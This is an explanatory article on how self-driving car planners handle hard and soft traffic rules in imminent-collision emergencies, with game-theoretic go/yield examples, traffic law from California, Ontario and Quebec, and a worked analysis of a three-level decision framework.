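# Whether self-driving cars should break soft traffic rules in emergencies, and how game-theoretic planners decide

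## How a driverless car decides, and what a traffic game is

An all-way stop is an intersection where every approach has a stop sign. Drivers must stop completely and then cross in the order they arrived, a rule that engineers call first-come-first-go. Suppose a driverless car arrives first, stops, and is about to set off when a second car comes from the right without slowing down. The rule lets the driverless car go first, but if it does, the two cars will probably collide.

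Most people would wait. A driverless car waits only if its planner, the software that chooses the car's next actions from sensor data, can put the danger ahead of the rule. Waiting here means giving up a turn, which few would call an offence. Breaking the rule is harder to accept when the driverless car arrived second, a truck is approaching from behind with no sign of braking, and the only way out is to take someone else's turn. Should the planner break the rule, and how would it work out that the danger justifies doing so? Some engineers approach the question through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

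Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) simulated the first of these scenes almost exactly in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their driverless car, called the ego vehicle, reached the intersection first, and the other vehicle failed to yield. The ego vehicle crashed into the other car when its planner scored options by order of arrival alone. The researchers then added a score for safety and reran the encounter, and the ego vehicle stopped in time. Only the scoring changed between the two runs, so the scoring caused the crash, though one simulated encounter proves little about real roads.

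### From sensors to steering

Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, divide driving into perception, decision making, motion planning and control. Many engineers treat prediction as a separate stage and group decision making and motion planning together as planning, so their sequence is sensing, prediction, planning and control.

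Sensing turns raw signals into a description of the scene. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company's cars carry three kinds of sensor: lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. At the all-way stop, the result might be "a car, 30 metres from the intersection, moving at 12 metres per second". Prediction extends that description a few seconds ahead. In this case, the car will reach the intersection in two and a half seconds unless it brakes. Planning decides what the ego vehicle does, usually in two steps. A behaviour planner picks the manoeuvre (go or yield), and a motion planner computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. Control then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle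 and braking.

A car can break a traffic rule because of a mistake at any of these stages. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, explains in *AI Transparency* that after a failure at a traffic light, its engineers ask whether the system missed the light, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver, or made the wrong decision with the right information. A truck that runs a red light because a camera missed the signal has broken the law, but its software never weighed whether to do so. Deliberate rule-breaking, the kind at issue here, happens in planning.

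Commercial systems do not always keep the stages separate. According to Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, Aurora's software proposes a broad set of behaviours that a truck could physically perform, ranks them with a scoring function learned largely from expert drivers, follows the best one, and repeats this many times a second. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory against what the company calls "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Neither account describes the choice as a game.

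Some of Waymo's competitors train a single "end-to-end" model that maps sensor data straight to driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president argues that this adds risk because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. Still, a pure end-to-end system has no obvious place for an engineer to specify that the car must always obey stop signs but can make exceptions to the order of arrival.

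### Constraints and costs

A planner can represent a rule as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint removes every option that breaks the rule, while a penalty keeps those options but makes the planner pick one only when the alternatives are worse. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) gives the example of following distance, where a planner can either require the gap *d* to stay at or above a minimum, *d* ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>, or penalize a smaller gap. Aurora treats stopping at red lights as a constraint, which it calls an "invariant". *A Three-Level Game-Theoretic Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2022) uses constraints for hard rules, which the planner may never break, and payoffs for soft rules, which it may break with a penalty.

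If every available trajectory breaks at least one constraint, the planner can't select any of them, just when a decision is most needed. Using costs instead always produces a decision, but other considerations can always outweigh any given cost.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that relies almost entirely on penalties. It replans ten times a second, looking three seconds ahead, and only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. Every driving rule, including the one against collisions, takes the form *g* ≤ *s*, where *g* measures how far the car exceeds the rule's limit and *s*, the "slack", is the excess the plan allows. The penalty for that slack is ρ*s*². The weight ρ is largest for collisions and road edges, orders of magnitude smaller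 for speed limits and red lights, smaller again for comfort, and smallest for efficiency.

Under that formula, the researchers acknowledge, a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can in principle outweigh the penalty for violating a safety rule. Small violations also carry almost no penalty because the formula squares the slack, so a slack of 0.1 is penalized a hundredth as much as a slack of 1. In their tests, compliance even with the safety rules settled slightly below 100 percent. They accepted this because the squared form made the calculation more reliable at ten decisions a second.

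### Two cars, four outcomes

A planner that uses only a weighted cost still treats the other car as part of the environment, whereas game theory models it as a second player that makes its own choices. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that score each combination of actions for each player. Higher payoffs are better. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, and the ego vehicle's payoff comes first in each cell.

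| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Ego vehicle yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A crash is by far the worst result for both cars. The car that crosses first gets a payoff of 3, the car that lets it through and follows gets 1, and if both wait, both get 0.

If the other car goes, the ego vehicle gets −10 by going too and 1 by yielding, so yielding is its best response, the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If the other car yields, the ego vehicle's best response is to go, which gets it 3 rather than 0. The other driver's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

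A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Liu and colleagues write the condition as *J<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*\*, *s*<sub>−*i*</sub>\*) ≥ *J<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>−*i*</sub>\*) for every player *i* and every action *s<sub>i</sub>* open to that player, where *J<sub>i</sub>* is the player's payoff, the stars mark the equilibrium choices, and *s*<sub>−*i*</sub> stands for what everyone else does. Two outcomes meet this condition: the ego vehicle goes while the other yields, or the reverse. If both go or both yield, either driver would do better by switching, because the cars get through safely only when they do different things.

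The table doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the drivers will reach. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random and goes with probability 3/14, which gives going and yielding the same average payoff. The drivers would then crash in about one of every 22 encounters, and both would wait in 62 percent of them.

First-come-first-go settles who goes first by changing the payoffs. Suppose the ego vehicle arrived first and the other driver loses 4 points for going out of turn. If the ego vehicle waits, the other driver now gets −1 for crossing, instead of 3, and 0 for waiting. If the ego vehicle goes, the other driver gets −14 for crossing and 1 for yielding. Yielding is better for that driver in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and leaves one equilibrium, in which the ego vehicle goes and the other car yields. Lin and Tian (2025) caution in *Scenario-based Decision-making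 Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

The opening scene shows how this result can fail. The equilibrium depends on both drivers considering the same table of payoffs, and a driver looking at a phone isn't considering it. If the ego vehicle plays its half of the equilibrium anyway, the outcome is the top-left cell. Once the other car is too close and too fast to stop, it can no longer yield, so only the other column applies. In that column, the ego vehicle does better by giving up its turn, for a payoff of 1 instead of −10. The planner therefore has to keep updating the table. The planner that Liu and colleagues designed does so every few milliseconds, using current positions and speeds.

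Pure caution can also fail. A planner that considers only the worst case compares −10 for going with 0 for yielding, so it yields. Two such planners wait for each other indefinitely. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) report in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* that an earlier stop-or-go game with six vehicles deadlocked in almost half of the simulation runs. Manas and colleagues worry that a single driverless car among people might also wait forever at a four-way stop if it never nudges forward, because human drivers expect some assertiveness.

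### Moving first

So far, both cars have chosen at the same time. In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to an action and the other sees it before responding. The leader chooses by predicting that response. In the original go/yield table, if the ego vehicle leads and goes, the other driver's best response is to yield, and the ego vehicle gets 3. If the ego vehicle leads and yields, the other driver goes, and the ego vehicle gets 1. The ego vehicle therefore goes, which leaves only one of the two equilibria as the outcome. If the other car led, it would go and the ego vehicle would yield.

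The outcome then depends on who leads. At intersections without signs or signals, Li and colleagues generally give the lead to the vehicle closer to the entrance, so having the right of way means moving first. They also noticed that drivers react with a delay, so the follower cannot see the leader's move instantly, as it would in the textbook version. Their follower instead prepares for the worst the leader might do. With the payoffs above, the follower would yield, and a leader who knows this goes.

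Leading can also change the result when a game has only one equilibrium. In an example from Hang and colleagues, a driverless car behind a slow bus can change lanes, and a car in the next lane can speed up or slow down. The example scores each outcome, and lower scores are better.

| | Other car accelerates | Other car decelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle changes lane** | 1, 6 | 3, 4 |
| **Ego vehicle stays** | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |

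If the ego vehicle and the other driver choose at the same time, changing lane has a lower cost for the ego vehicle whatever the other driver does. The ego vehicle therefore changes lane, the other driver slows down, and the costs are 3 and 4. If the ego vehicle chooses first, it can commit to staying in its lane. The other driver then accelerates past, and the costs fall to 2 and 3. Both are better off because the ego vehicle has visibly given up the option of changing lane, which it would otherwise have taken.

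### The other driver reacts

It would be simpler to forecast where the other car is going and plan around that, without modelling a game, but where the other car goes depends partly on what the driverless car does. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that a driverless car changes what other drivers do whether or not its software takes this into account, and that ignoring the effect produces defensive driving that people find hard to read. They modelled the human as someone who roughly maximises a reward, learned the reward from examples of human driving, and let the car plan with that model. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, which prompted the human to go first, although nobody had programmed this as a signal. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*,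 had the car inch forward to find out whether it could go, and found that this car drove more efficiently than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

At the all-way stop, a forecast made in advance can fail in two ways. Manas and colleagues point out that planners usually rely on predictions that assume other drivers obey the law. Such a prediction would send the driverless car into the path of the car that runs the stop sign. A forecast that extends the other car's current motion would avoid that crash, but it wouldn't help when two stopped cars are each waiting for the other to move. Testing against recorded traffic has the same problem. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to what the driverless car does.

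Human drivers also don't always make the best response, unlike the follower in a textbook game. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) allows for this by giving the human follower a noisy decision rule, which assigns a probability to each possible response. A harder problem is that people learn. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator shared a simulated road with a car that played leader. They yielded at first, but over 36 trials they learned to ignore or avoid the car. The researchers had rewarded the car for holding people up, so the result may exaggerate how people would respond to a car that obstructed them less. Still, it suggests that a planner cannot count on people to keep responding as they did before.

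### What counts as an emergency

Engineers and lawyers use the word "emergency" for at least three different situations on the road, and a planner needs different things in each.

One kind of emergency is a fault in the vehicle itself, which limits what the vehicle can still do. Aurora's *Assurance Through Safety Cases* has a "fail-safe" principle, which requires the truck to avoid endangering anyone even with a problem such as a damaged sensor or a blown tyre. Waabi's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment*, from another driverless-truck company, says that its vehicles can reach a "minimal risk condition" after a fault, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

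Another is the presence of an ambulance, a fire engine or the police, when the difficulty is recognising who has authority over the road at that moment. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer's signal can override the ordinary rule, so a car that follows it is obeying the law.

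The remaining sense is an imminent collision, where a crash is likely within seconds unless someone changes course or speed. The ego vehicle is working properly, nobody in authority is directing traffic, and the ordinary rules still apply, so breaking one needs a justification. From here on, "emergency" means this kind of imminent collision.

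## Which traffic rules are hard and which are soft

The justification needed to break a traffic rule depends partly on the rule. Engineers call some rules hard and others soft, but a rule can be soft in three ways. It is soft in the planner if the software may break it but scores a plan lower for doing so. It is soft in law if it only determines who goes first or calls for courtesy, and softer still if it isn't in any statute. It is soft in practice if drivers often break it and rarely face consequences.

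A rule can be soft in one of these ways and strict in another. Speed limits are soft in practice on many roads, but under the Government of Ontario's *Highway Traffic Act* (1990), the fine for speeding grows with every kilometre per hour over the limit. A court can also suspend the licence of a driver who was 50 km/h or more over. Many drivers roll through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop and Liu and colleagues make it a hard rule. Drivers mostly respect the order of crossing at an all-way stop, but several legal codes leave it out, and Liu and colleagues let their planner break it.

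Confusing these senses leads to bad design. Speeding isn't necessarily safe for a planner to allow just because everyone does it, and other drivers may rely on a rule that appears in no statute. Below, "soft" alone means soft in the planner.

### Is first-come-first-go a law?

The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives the right of way at an intersection without signs to the vehicle that arrives first, and requires drivers at a four-way stop to stop and then follow the same order. Section 21800 of the Vehicle Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), instead gives priority to a vehicle that has already entered the intersection, regardless of which arrived first. If two vehicles enter at the same time and every approach has a stop sign, the driver on the left must yield "to the vehicle on his or her immediate right".

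A neighbouring section, 21802, requires drivers at a stop sign to wait for approaching traffic, but it "does not apply where stop signs are erected upon all approaches", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. Neither section mentions the order of arrival.

The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that US states can adopt, doesn't mention it either. Its text, in the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices' *2000 UVC Definitions and Chapter 11 (Rules of the Road)*, requires a driver at a stop sign to stop, then yield to any vehicle in the intersection or approaching "so closely as to constitute an immediate hazard". When two vehicles approach or enter at about the same time, the one on the left must yield.

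Suppose one car has waited at its stop line for five seconds when a second car stops on another approach. The waiting car isn't in the intersection and, being stationary, is hardly an immediate hazard. On the wording alone, the second driver may go, though most people would call that jumping the queue. A columnist in Kitsap Daily News read Washington State's law the same way. Under the state's driver guide, the first vehicle to arrive goes first, but the columnist called this "an interpretation of the law".

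Ontario comes closer to making the order a duty. Under section 136 of its Act, a driver at a stop sign must stop and yield to traffic that is in the intersection or dangerously close. Drivers approaching on the other road must then yield to anyone who has done so, which gives a driver who stops first priority over one who is still rolling up. If the first driver hesitates until the second has also stopped and yielded, the section gives neither priority. Its heading, "Stop at through highway", suggests that the drafters had in mind a side road joining a main road.

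Ontario's handbook provides the missing rule for all-way stops. Under the Government of Ontario's *Driving through intersections*, drivers must yield to "the first vehicle to come to a complete stop", and if two stop together, the one on the left yields. However, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *The Official Ministry of Transportation (MTO) Driver’s Handbook* is by its own description only a guide, and it refers readers to the Act for official purposes. Section 135 of the Act also contains a right-hand rule, but it covers only intersections without stop signs, yield signs or signals.

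The Government of Quebec's *Knowing how to manoeuvre at intersections* requires drivers at an all-way stop to yield to "any vehicle that has reached the intersection before you". Going in order of arrival is therefore a duty in Quebec, partly a duty in Ontario, and a convention in California and under the Uniform Vehicle Code.

These provisions all specify when a driver must yield, and none requires a driver to go, so giving up a turn breaks no right-of-way rule. Ontario does forbid driving so slowly that it blocks traffic, except when safe operation requires it. Drivers are also taught to give way when others fail to. British Columbia's public insurer, ICBC, tells drivers that even with the right of way, they must do all they can to avoid a crash, and the Ottawa Safety Council expects a driver to yield if another car enters out of turn.

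Whether taking a turn to escape a truck breaks the law depends on the place and on whether another car has already started to cross.

### Where planners draw the line

In Liu and colleagues' planner, the hard rules are to stop at a red light and to come to a complete stop at a stop sign. A filter removes any action that breaks them before the game begins. The crossing order is a soft rule, so the planner scores it. Yielding always scores 0.5. Going scores 1 if the ego vehicle arrived before every road user whose path crosses its own, and 0 otherwise.

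Going out of turn therefore scores half a point less than waiting, and giving up a turn scores half a point less than going. The planner combines this score with a separate safety score, using an adjustable weight. Unless safety has zero weight, a large enough danger can outweigh the half point and lead the car to go out of turn or give up its turn.

The rule score is crude. The penalty for pushing in is the same whether the car pushes in front of one car or three, and whether they have waited one second or thirty. The penalty for giving up a turn is also the same as for taking someone else's, although only taking someone else's turn can be an offence.

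Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, classify road users rather than rules. A road user's right of way is absolute, either high or low, when the rules settle who goes first. Pedestrians and cyclists on or near the road have absolute high right of way, and a vehicle facing a red light has absolute low right of way. Right of way is relative when the rules favour one road user but don't settle who goes first. For example, a driver on the side road at a yield sign has lower priority but may still cross first if the gap is big enough.

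Every traffic rule in Shu and colleagues' design is soft in the planner's sense. At an all-way stop, they give the vehicle closest to its stop line neutral priority and every other vehicle absolute low priority. Absolute low priority is an extreme value of a number that shapes how the model expects each road user to behave. A vehicle with that priority can still go, although the rule sounds stricter about crossing order than Liu and colleagues' design. Stopping at the line, which is a hard rule for Liu and colleagues, is only a cost here, calculated from the square of the difference between the length of the planned path and the distance to the line.

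A planner that treats stopping at a stop sign as a soft rule, with a penalty for breaking it, can still bring a vehicle to a full stop. Shu and colleagues tested their planner on a university shuttle bus at a two-way stop, and the bus stopped at the sign before crossing. The test doesn't show what the bus would do if stopping were dangerous.

The two planners also measure the order differently, and neither measure quite matches the law. Liu and colleagues use arrival, Shu and colleagues use distance to the stop line, and Ontario's handbook uses the first complete stop. A car that brakes late and hard can stop completely before one that arrived earlier and is still creeping up to its line. Once both cars are waiting at their lines, their distances no longer show which stopped first. For ties, Shu and colleagues cite Ontario's traffic regulations as giving priority to the vehicle on the right,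 but at an all-way stop that rule comes from the handbook, not the Act.

Li and colleagues represent the crossing order by making the car with priority the leader of the game, rather than by using a constraint or a cost. They point out that when four cars reach a four-way intersection together, each has another car on its right, so every car must yield under the right-hand rule, which can cause a deadlock. Liu and colleagues' measure of arrival has no value for a tie. In a tie, one car has to move without a clear right to do so, which is a reason to keep the crossing order soft even when nobody is in danger.

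Engineers also disagree about red lights. Aurora, like Liu and colleagues, treats stopping at a red light as a constraint, whereas Hajieghrary and colleagues only penalize running one.

### Eight rules and the emergencies that test them

The emergencies in this table are illustrative. Each is a case where keeping the rule could cause a collision or make one worse.

| Rule | Legal status | Usual treatment in planners | Emergency that tests it |
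|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Duty to stop and wait; NCUTCD's text allows some turns after a full stop | Hard for Liu and colleagues and Aurora; a cost for Shu and colleagues | A truck behind the waiting ego vehicle fails to brake |
| Full stop at a stop sign | Duty, unless a police officer directs the driver to proceed | Hard for Liu and colleagues; a cost for Shu and colleagues | The car behind is too close to stop on a wet road |
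| Crossing order | Convention in California, duty in Quebec, partly a duty in Ontario | Soft for Liu and colleagues; sets priority for Shu and colleagues | A truck approaches from behind when it is another car's turn |
| Solid centre line | Drivers may not cross a no-passing line, except to get round an obstruction | A large cost if the line marks the edge of the drivable space | A load falls from the vehicle ahead and the oncoming lane is empty |
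| Speed limit | Duty; Ontario's fines rise with the excess | A cost | Speeding up would clear the path of a car running a red light |
| Mounting the kerb | NCUTCD's text forbids leaving the roadway to pass on the right | A large cost for leaving the road | An oncoming truck drifts into the lane and the pavement is empty |
| Safe distance | A "reasonable and prudent" gap, with no fixed number | A constraint or a cost | A car cuts in, and braking hard to restore the gap invites a crash from behind |
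| Yielding to pedestrians | Duty at crosswalks; at Ontario's marked crossovers, drivers wait until the person has left the roadway | Absolute high priority for Shu and colleagues | A truck closes from behind while someone crosses in front |

The truck threatens the ego vehicle in the same way in the first and last rows. But if a pedestrian is crossing in front, driving forward moves the danger from the people in the car to the pedestrian. A planner that scored only the ego vehicle's safety would treat the two cases the same.

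The rules in the legal column can also bend in several ways. A safe following distance depends on speed, traffic and the state of the road. Speeding fines increase with the size of the violation, rather like a planner's cost. The centre-line rule has a written exception that lets a driver cross to get round an obstruction, but the driver must yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard.

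### A red light with a truck behind

The main objection to hard rules comes from the case in the first row of the table. The ego vehicle is waiting at a red light, the crossing road is empty, and a truck 45 metres behind is approaching at 15 metres per second without braking. If the ego vehicle stays, the truck will hit it at that speed in three seconds.

If the ego vehicle instead accelerates immediately at 3 metres per second squared, the gap in metres after *t* seconds is 45 − 15*t* + 1.5*t*². The gap shrinks to 7.5 metres after five seconds and then grows, so the truck never reaches the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle waits one second before accelerating, the truck hits it at a closing speed of about 6.7 metres per second, compared with 15 if it stays still.

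A planner that treats the red light as a hard rule can't do this. Its filter removes "go" before the game is played, so the planner can only choose "yield", however bad the result. In Liu and colleagues' design, a safety check after the game can replace a dangerous choice, but its backup at an intersection is also to yield. The design assumes that standing still is safe, which is not true here.

Making the red light soft wouldn't be enough to fix this. Liu and colleagues designed their safety score for crossing traffic, so it favours yielding more strongly the sooner another vehicle will reach the ego vehicle's path. A truck approaching from behind calls for the opposite response, but if engineers put it into the same formula, the score would favour staying put more strongly as the truck approached. The planner also needs to represent the danger of waiting, even at an all-way stop, where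 the crossing order is already soft.

Defenders of hard rules can reply that a short list of absolute rules makes the car predictable. Drivers on the crossing road count on cars at a red light to stay put. Ontario's handbook advises drivers facing a green light to go through carefully at a steady speed, so they may have little time to react if a car pulls out. In the example, the self-driving car travels 37.5 metres in the five seconds before the gap starts to grow, which would take it all the way across a typical intersection in many places. It could avoid a rear-end collision but have a side impact with a car or cyclist that had been hidden behind a parked van.

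Hard rules are also easier to check. If stopping at a red light is a hard rule, an engineer needs only the signal's colour and the car's position to tell whether the planner obeyed it. If the planner may cross on red to avoid a crash, the engineer must also work out whether the crash would really have happened and whether the data available at the time supported that prediction. Sensor errors also matter more under the soft rule, because the planner could run a red light to avoid a truck that isn't there.

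This reply is convincing against treating a red light as one factor among many, since a planner could then run the light for comfort or a shorter journey. It is weaker against a narrow exception. The law itself has exceptions, since the Uniform Vehicle Code allows some turns on red, and Ontario requires drivers to obey a police officer directing traffic even when the ordinary rules require something else. A hard rule without these exceptions would keep the car waiting when the law allowed or even required it to move.

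Engineers could write an emergency exception in the same form as the one for the centre line, with a stated condition and a remaining duty to others. The condition might be that a vehicle behind can no longer stop in time, and the duty that the self-driving car must not enter anyone else's path. Comfort and journey time would then not affect whether the car crossed. The exception would still be harder to check than a traffic signal, because both parts depend on predictions. In the example, the planner would have to predict that the truck won't brake or swerve and that the road ahead will stay clear for five seconds.

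## Filter, game and safety check: the three-level framework

The three-level framework that Liu and colleagues published in 2022 can bend only soft rules, and it does so in the middle level, where the planner plays a game against the other car. Shu and colleagues say the framework decides whether to break soft rules "in emergency scenarios". In 2025, Liu and colleagues summarised the framework again, with payoffs for an all-way stop simple enough to work through by hand. Under those payoffs, Shu and colleagues' description fits a car that gives up its turn much better than one that takes another car's turn.

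### Three levels at one stop sign

Suppose the ego vehicle plans to drive straight across an all-way stop while a second car approaches on the crossing road. Each car can either yield or go.

At the first level, the hard-rule filter removes "go" from the planner's options until the ego vehicle has stopped completely. Before then, the planner has only one available action.

At the second level, the planner fills in a table of payoffs for going or yielding, looks for the Nash equilibrium, and chooses the ego vehicle's action in that equilibrium. The order of arrival affects the decision only at this level, as part of the payoffs.

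At the third level, the planner checks whether the chosen action is safe, and yields instead if it isn't. Then the cycle starts again.

Because the safety check can overrule the game, a badly chosen payoff alone shouldn't send the car into danger. But the game has only two actions, going and yielding. It leaves out creeping forward, swerving, and slowing just enough to let someone pass, any of which a human driver might try in the last seconds before a crash.

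### What the payoff measures

The ego vehicle's payoff for an action is a weighted average of two scores:

*J* = β*J<sub>s</sub>* + (1 − β)*J<sub>r</sub>*

*J<sub>s</sub>* is the score for safety, *J<sub>r</sub>* is the score for keeping to the order of arrival, and β is a weight from 0 (only the order counts) to 1 (only safety counts).

The safety score depends on two times. The time-to-collision, *T<sub>c</sub>*, is how long the other car will take to reach the ego vehicle's line of travel. The time-of-safe-crossing, *T<sub>s</sub>*, is how long the ego vehicle will take to clear the intersection. Liu and colleagues calculate both by dividing the distance each car must travel by its current speed. Their *T<sub>c</sub>* is an arrival time and doesn't imply that the cars will collide. Other engineers define time-to-collision differently. For example, in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making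 Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, Li, Hua and Sun (2024) calculate it from the two cars' relative position and velocity.

The safety scores for the two actions are:

*J<sub>s</sub>*(yield) = θ<sub>1</sub>(*T<sub>s</sub>* − θ<sub>2</sub>*T<sub>c</sub>*)

*J<sub>s</sub>*(go) = θ<sub>3</sub>(*T<sub>c</sub>* − θ<sub>4</sub>*T<sub>s</sub>*)

The four θs are constants that engineers can tune. Going scores well when the other car is still several seconds away and the ego vehicle can clear quickly, while yielding scores well when the other car is nearly there and the ego vehicle is slow to clear.

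As before, the rule score for yielding is 0.5. The rule score for going, *r*, is 1 if the ego vehicle arrived first and 0 if it didn't. Rule scores stay between 0 and 1, but the safety score grows with the number of seconds and has no upper limit, so safety can always outweigh the order of arrival unless β is zero.

Both safety scores measure only timing, not how bad a crash would be. A car 20 metres away at 8 metres per second and a car 40 metres away at 16 metres per second both have a *T<sub>c</sub>* of 2.5 seconds, so they produce the same payoffs. The faster car has four times the kinetic energy at the same mass and has to brake twice as hard to stop in time. A cyclist and a loaded truck with the same arrival time also produce the same payoffs.

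### When the ego vehicle goes

With all four θs set to 1, the safety score for going is *T<sub>c</sub>* − *T<sub>s</sub>*. This is the safety margin, the time until the other car reaches the conflict point minus the time the ego vehicle needs to clear. The safety score for yielding is the same number with the sign reversed. The two payoffs are then:

*J*(go) = β(*T<sub>c</sub>* − *T<sub>s</sub>*) + (1 − β)*r*

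*J*(yield) = β(*T<sub>s</sub>* − *T<sub>c</sub>*) + 0.5(1 − β)

The ego vehicle goes when the first is at least as large as the second. Moving the safety terms to one side and the rule terms to the other gives 2β(*T<sub>c</sub>* − *T<sub>s</sub>*) ≥ (1 − β)(0.5 − *r*), and dividing by 2β gives the condition:

*T<sub>c</sub>* − *T<sub>s</sub>* ≥ (1 − β)(0.5 − *r*) / 2β

The right-hand side is the smallest safety margin at which the car will go. It is negative for a car that arrived first and positive by the same amount for a car that arrived second.

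| β | Smallest margin if the ego vehicle arrived first | Smallest margin if it arrived second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, it always goes | None is enough, it never goes |
| 0.1 | −2.25 s | 2.25 s |
| 0.2 | −1 s | 1 s |
| 1/3 | −0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.5 | −0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| 1 | 0 s | 0 s |

One weight therefore controls two kinds of behaviour that an engineer would want to set separately. A weight that makes the ego vehicle wait for a larger time margin before going out of turn also makes it accept a smaller margin when the turn is its own. For example, if the engineer wants it to go out of turn only with two seconds to spare, β must be 1/9. With that weight, the ego vehicle will also take its own turn when the other car is due at the conflict point two seconds before the ego vehicle can clear it.

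### A worked case

Suppose the ego vehicle arrived first, stopped, and has set off again. It is moving at 5 metres per second and has 15 metres left before it clears the intersection, so *T<sub>s</sub>* is 3 seconds. The other car is 20 metres from the conflict point and moving at 8 metres per second, so *T<sub>c</sub>* is 2.5 seconds and the safety margin is −0.5 seconds.

| β | Payoff for going | Payoff for yielding | Decision |
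|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Go |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yield |

Yielding has a payoff of 0.5 at every value of the weight β because its safety and rule scores are both 0.5. The payoff for going falls as β rises, reaching 0.5 at β = 1/3. Above that weight, the ego vehicle yields.

Whether the ego vehicle should go depends on the other driver. If neither car changes speed, the ego vehicle will still be 2.5 metres short of clearing the intersection when the other car reaches its path, and they will probably collide. But the other driver could stop before the conflict point by braking gently, at 1.6 metres per second squared, and a driver approaching a stop sign should be about to brake anyway. Going is reasonable if the driver is about to brake and dangerous if the driver hasn't seen the sign. No value of β is right in both cases, because *T<sub>c</sub>* is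 calculated as if the other car will keep its current speed. The planner needs evidence of what the driver will do, such as whether the car has begun to slow.

The weight also determines how late the ego vehicle gives up its turn. If it needs three more seconds to clear, it yields at β = 0.5 when the other car is less than 2.75 seconds away, at β = 0.2 when the other car is less than 2 seconds away, and at β = 0.1 only when the other car is less than 0.75 seconds away. A car moving at 5 metres per second takes one second to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so yielding at 0.75 seconds may be too late. Below β = 1/13, the ego vehicle won't yield in this case, however close the other car gets.

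### With and without the safety score

The crash that Liu and colleagues simulated, described earlier, corresponds to β = 0, where the planner uses only the rule score. This worked as long as the other car kept to the order of arrival. When the other car didn't, the payoff was still 1 for going and 0.5 for yielding right up to the impact, so repeating the decision every few milliseconds didn't change it. In the second run, the safety score lowered the payoff for going as the other car came closer, so the ego vehicle stopped.

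A working safety check at the third level should have prevented the first crash whatever the payoffs were, so the crash suggests that no effective check was running. The 2025 paper concentrates on the middle level. Its comparison is good evidence that basing the game on crossing order alone is dangerous, but only weak evidence about the whole framework. Its account of the two runs also omits the speeds and the value of β. The worked case shows that a car with a small β might stop too late or never, so one successful stop doesn't establish that the safety score works at every weight.

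The paper's proof that the ego vehicle's decision is safe assumes that the payoffs are "well-designed" enough for the Nash decision to be safe for the cars in the game. That assumption failed in the first run, and it would fail in the worked case at β = 0.2 if the other driver didn't brake.

### Two threshold tests instead of a game

With two cars, the ego vehicle's payoff depends on the other car's position, speed and time of arrival. It doesn't depend on what the other car chooses to do. At β = 0.5, the ego vehicle's payoffs in the worked case are:

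| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle goes** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Ego vehicle yields** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In an ordinary go/yield game, going has a high payoff if the other car yields and a very low one if it doesn't. Here, going has the same payoff whether the other car yields or the two cars crash. The ego vehicle has no reason to predict what the other driver will do, since its best action is the same either way. The other car's payoffs follow the same design, so the "equilibrium" is only the result of separately testing whether each car's own safety margin is large enough.

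These tests can lead both cars to yield. In an ordinary go/yield game that wouldn't normally be an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by going while the other waits. Suppose that in the worked case the other car needs 3.1 seconds to travel the 25 metres it takes to clear the intersection, and the ego vehicle is 12 metres, or 2.4 seconds, from the other car's path. The other car's safety margin is then about −0.7 seconds. Because it arrived second, it needs a margin of at least 0.25 seconds at β = 0.5, so it yields. The ego vehicle yields too, and with these payoffs both waiting is an equilibrium.

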